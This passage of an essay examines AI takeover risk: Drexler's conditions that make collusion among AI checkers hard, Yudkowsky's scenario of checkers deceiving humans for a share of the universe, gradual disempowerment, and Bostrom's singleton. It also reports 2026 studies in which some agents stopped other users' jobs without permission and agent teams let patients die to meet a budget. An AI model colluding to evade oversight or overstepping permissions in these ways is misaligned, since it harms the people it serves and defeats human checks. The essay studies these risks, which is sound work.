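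The possibility of a takeover is dangerous in itself. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that one of the several countries with nuclear weapons might strike first if it believed another country's AI was about to take control of the world. To prevent this, a government could help keep any one project from getting too far ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Wider access would shorten the leader's lead, but it would also give more people the means to build a dangerous system.

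### Collusion against people

Several equally powerful systems might still gain more by cooperating with one another than by protecting people. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 technical report, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers can prevent this. People could have some systems propose plans, others look for faults and others carry out small parts of the work, instead of asking one superintelligent system to plan and carry out a large project. People would then choose between the plans with AI advice.

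None of these systems has to be trustworthy if enough conditions make collusion hard. Drexler lists the following:

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can succeed without it | The whole scheme fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few fixed channels |
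| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Limited to each task |

Suppose ten systems examine a plan that would secretly harm people, and a warning from any one of them would stop it. If each has an 80% chance of staying silent and they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 11% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always reach the same decision, all ten stay silent 80% of the time. Language models acting as sellers were also less able to keep prices high when their planning horizons or data differed.

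Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, thinks that using AI systems to check one another will fail once they become capable enough. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagines a system whose only goal is to make staples designing tiny machines, while a system whose only goal is to make paperclips checks the designs for danger. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both gain by deceiving people. People can't join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky therefore expects twenty such systems to cooperate and exclude humanity.

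Suppose the paperclip system is the checker, and its reward for an honest warning is worth a thousandth of all the resources it could ever use. The designer offers it half of those resources to collude. The checker gains by colluding if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that the designer will keep its word. Making promises hard to verify wouldn't help much, because the offer is so large.

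A checker whose only goal is to make its current report accurate would have no use for half the universe. Drexler doesn't think highly capable AI has to be an agent with far-reaching goals, and he would use fixed models that treat each problem separately. Yudkowsky doubts that people can tell what goals a highly capable system has, since it can behave in ways that mislead them. The disagreement is therefore less about the number of systems than about whether developers can reliably build powerful ones with no goals beyond the task.

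The behavior of today's agents doesn't settle whether competing AI systems would collude. The vending-machine agents could communicate freely and dealt with each other repeatedly, which met several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. But they couldn't make binding promises, and one of their cartels broke down over a single cent. Systems that could verify one another's code would have overcome that weakness.

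Drexler's argument also assumes that somebody designs the whole arrangement. One careful developer can decide which systems may communicate and which should have opposing objectives. In a market where different companies own the AI systems, nobody makes these decisions for all of them, and the owners may want their systems to communicate and remember past dealings because that makes them more useful.

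### When nobody needs people

Competition could leave people powerless even if AI systems never collude and always obey the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could become less responsive to people without any system trying to seize power.

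Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI did nearly all the work, and taxes on wages supplied only 3% of its revenue, the same strike would hardly affect it. The government might then pay more attention to the companies that supply the rest, and those companies could use their influence to obtain laws that help them replace even more people. Kulveit and his co-authors stress that when people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it faster in another.

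Having many AI developers doesn't prevent people from handing over decisions to AI, and could hasten it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower than a rival that doesn't, which puts pressure on its managers to hand over more decisions too. In Thompson's model, people can flee to a rival AI, but this protects them only while the rival gains from taking them in.

The outcome isn't inevitable. Pensioners and children already live on what other people produce, and the law protects their property whether or not they work. People could keep votes and shares in the companies that own AI systems. But this protection would last only as long as courts and parliaments enforced it, and they are among the institutions that would depend less on people. Kulveit and his co-authors describe how people could lose influence but don't estimate how fast it would happen.

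### What only a singleton could do

Bostrom describes an even bleaker result of unrestrained competition. He imagines computer-based minds that hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally to make their personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves lose out to more efficient ones. The economy might end up with extraordinary technology and no conscious being to enjoy it. Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident that competition won't lead to this outcome, though he doesn't predict it.

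He considers two remedies. The first is to prevent the creation of minds that care only about growth, but such minds might keep arising through learning and new combinations of programs, and stopping every such change would require a static society. The second is to change economic incentives, for instance by taxing the replacement of conscious minds and subsidizing those that value friendship or art.

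One country can't give up growth for other values for long without falling far behind its rivals. Suppose two equally rich powers grow at 4% a year, and one spends enough on art and leisure to lower its growth to 3%. After a century, the slower power has about 28% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1%. A singleton that governed both could tax the faster one until they grew equally, and it could accept the lower growth because it would have no outside rivals. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton can control evolution.

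Bostrom thinks leaving the matter to private spending wouldn't solve it. Powerful agents that care only about growth might steal from others, or claim the unowned resources of space before anyone else does. The agents that value art might also change over generations. And a million people might all want future minds to be happy, yet each leave the others to pay for it.

The argument is strongest if pursuing things worth having for their own sake slows growth permanently. Carlsmith's utilitarian avoids this slowdown by putting off pursuing those things until the competition is over. Anyone who wants to enjoy life during the competition can't wait, so they need protection more than the utilitarian does.

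Bostrom's examples of a singleton, which need not be a single AI, include a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself.

### A bad goal with no rivals

The main danger is that the singleton might have bad goals or make a terrible mistake. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better results elsewhere. Bostrom acknowledges that these corrections wouldn't work in a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to stay in power forever. Maintaining a variety of societies within the singleton's borders could reduce the risk, but only a good singleton would have a reason to do so.

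Hicks's monopolist relaxed because he was a person who enjoyed a quiet life, but an AI singleton might not relax. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took care to prevent it. More energy and materials help with most goals, including making cement or paperclips, so a system would have a motive to acquire them even without rivals.

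The cement program still turned the entire quarry into cement when it was alone on its island. Bostrom's claim that a singleton does not have to maximize output therefore means only that it has slack, because no competitor forces it to maximize. A government elected by people who like leisure might use that slack well, but a single-minded optimizer would have no use for it.

A limited goal might not limit the program's demands on resources either. After counting its stock, the version that stops valuing extra cement after a million tonnes might be 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Counting again, guarding the warehouse and storing spare cement would each make it slightly surer, so if it values nothing else, it has no reason to stop. To make it stop, its designers would have to give it something else to value that extra effort would harm, or directly limit its effort.

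A singleton, however, would remove the pressure to be selfish that Hendrycks fears. The cement program that spares rivers might die out among a thousand competitors, but it could go on sparing rivers indefinitely if it ruled alone. Without competition, the ruling system keeps its goal, good or bad, so how it won matters a great deal. A race might select a developer that had skipped safety checks, and that developer's victory would make its mistakes permanent.

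In January 2026 Millidge compared a world with one dominant AI system, which he calls AI monotheism, to a world with many, which he calls AI polytheism. He argues that developers get only one chance to give a dominant system good goals, whereas with many systems they can learn from failures and do better with the next one. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen a model like it, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models led to methods that work reasonably well.

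Millidge argues that a world of many systems could survive a few harmful ones, as societies survive criminals, provided defence is about as easy as attack. But he also expects competition, or the systems' influence on one another's opinions, to push them away from human values over time, even if they all start out sharing those values. Measures that stop a bad AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a good AI from disabling dangerous ones. He doesn't conclude whether a world of many systems is safer than a world with one dominant system.

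### One agent or several

Nobody can experiment on a singleton, but researchers have compared one AI agent with several on the same tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines groups of users who wanted more than a shared resource could provide. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

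In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a software release, but there wasn't enough capacity to test them all. In the third, a clinic with a full day had to move someone's routine appointment to see an urgent patient. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The results for the first two settings are the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable. The clinic results are how often the urgent patient was seen in time and the other patient got a new appointment.

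| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the remaining setting, users placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often.

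Greed explains little of this, since many agents did nothing when they shared the computing budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. The agents from OpenAI and Alibaba, however, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities, though the users whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

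Failures in the group orders were often due to timing. The special request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without the block.

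Other simple measures also closed the gap. Adding an agent told to direct the others and rank jobs by value raised the scores of Claude teams of four and eight above the single agent's, but not those of teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day, use information from relatives and finish booking before the call ended. Success with Opus 5 rose to 95.3%, above the single agent, which hadn't received these instructions. The original gap was therefore not an unavoidable result of using several agents.

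In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a common goal. In the main experiments, either one Claude agent or a team of nine wrote a small program. The team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and a programmer for each part. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost \$4,000, discharge cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below \$1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Even if the program identified every case correctly, half of the patients with sepsis would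 die if it stayed within the budget.

Teams of agents gave up more lives to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents recommended news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from the model's general ability or its results on a different task.

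Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Single agents' average advantage across the models fell from 24 points to about 4 after the researchers allowed for these differences. That doesn't prove the differences caused the gap. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. The link was weaker for the news articles.

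Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. A similar measure worked for teams that wrote consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, some of them for ethically doubtful clients.

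Neither study tests a singleton. The single agents worked for users who chose their task and could replace them afterwards, and the agents couldn't prevent this. They didn't have to defeat any rivals to get the job, and a failure in one run had no effect on the next. The comparison was about who should do a piece of work, so it doesn't address the dispute over what happens when nobody can take the work away from a singleton.

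The teams weren't much like a world of rival powers either. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the agents all ran on the same model and worked for the same client, so they had little reason to expose one another. Paliskara and colleagues gave their agents different users, but these agents couldn't win customers from one another or be replaced for serving people badly. Their single agent also saw every user's request at once, which would be an advantage even if that agent were no better at weighing the requests.

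Researchers could test the case for many systems more directly by giving one agent a harmful goal and enough access to pursue it, then checking whether the other agents notice and stop it. They could vary how much stronger the harmful agent is, whether the others share its training, and what it can offer them to ignore its actions. The results could show when rivals restrain a harmful agent, though the test would still take place in a laboratory where people can switch everything off.
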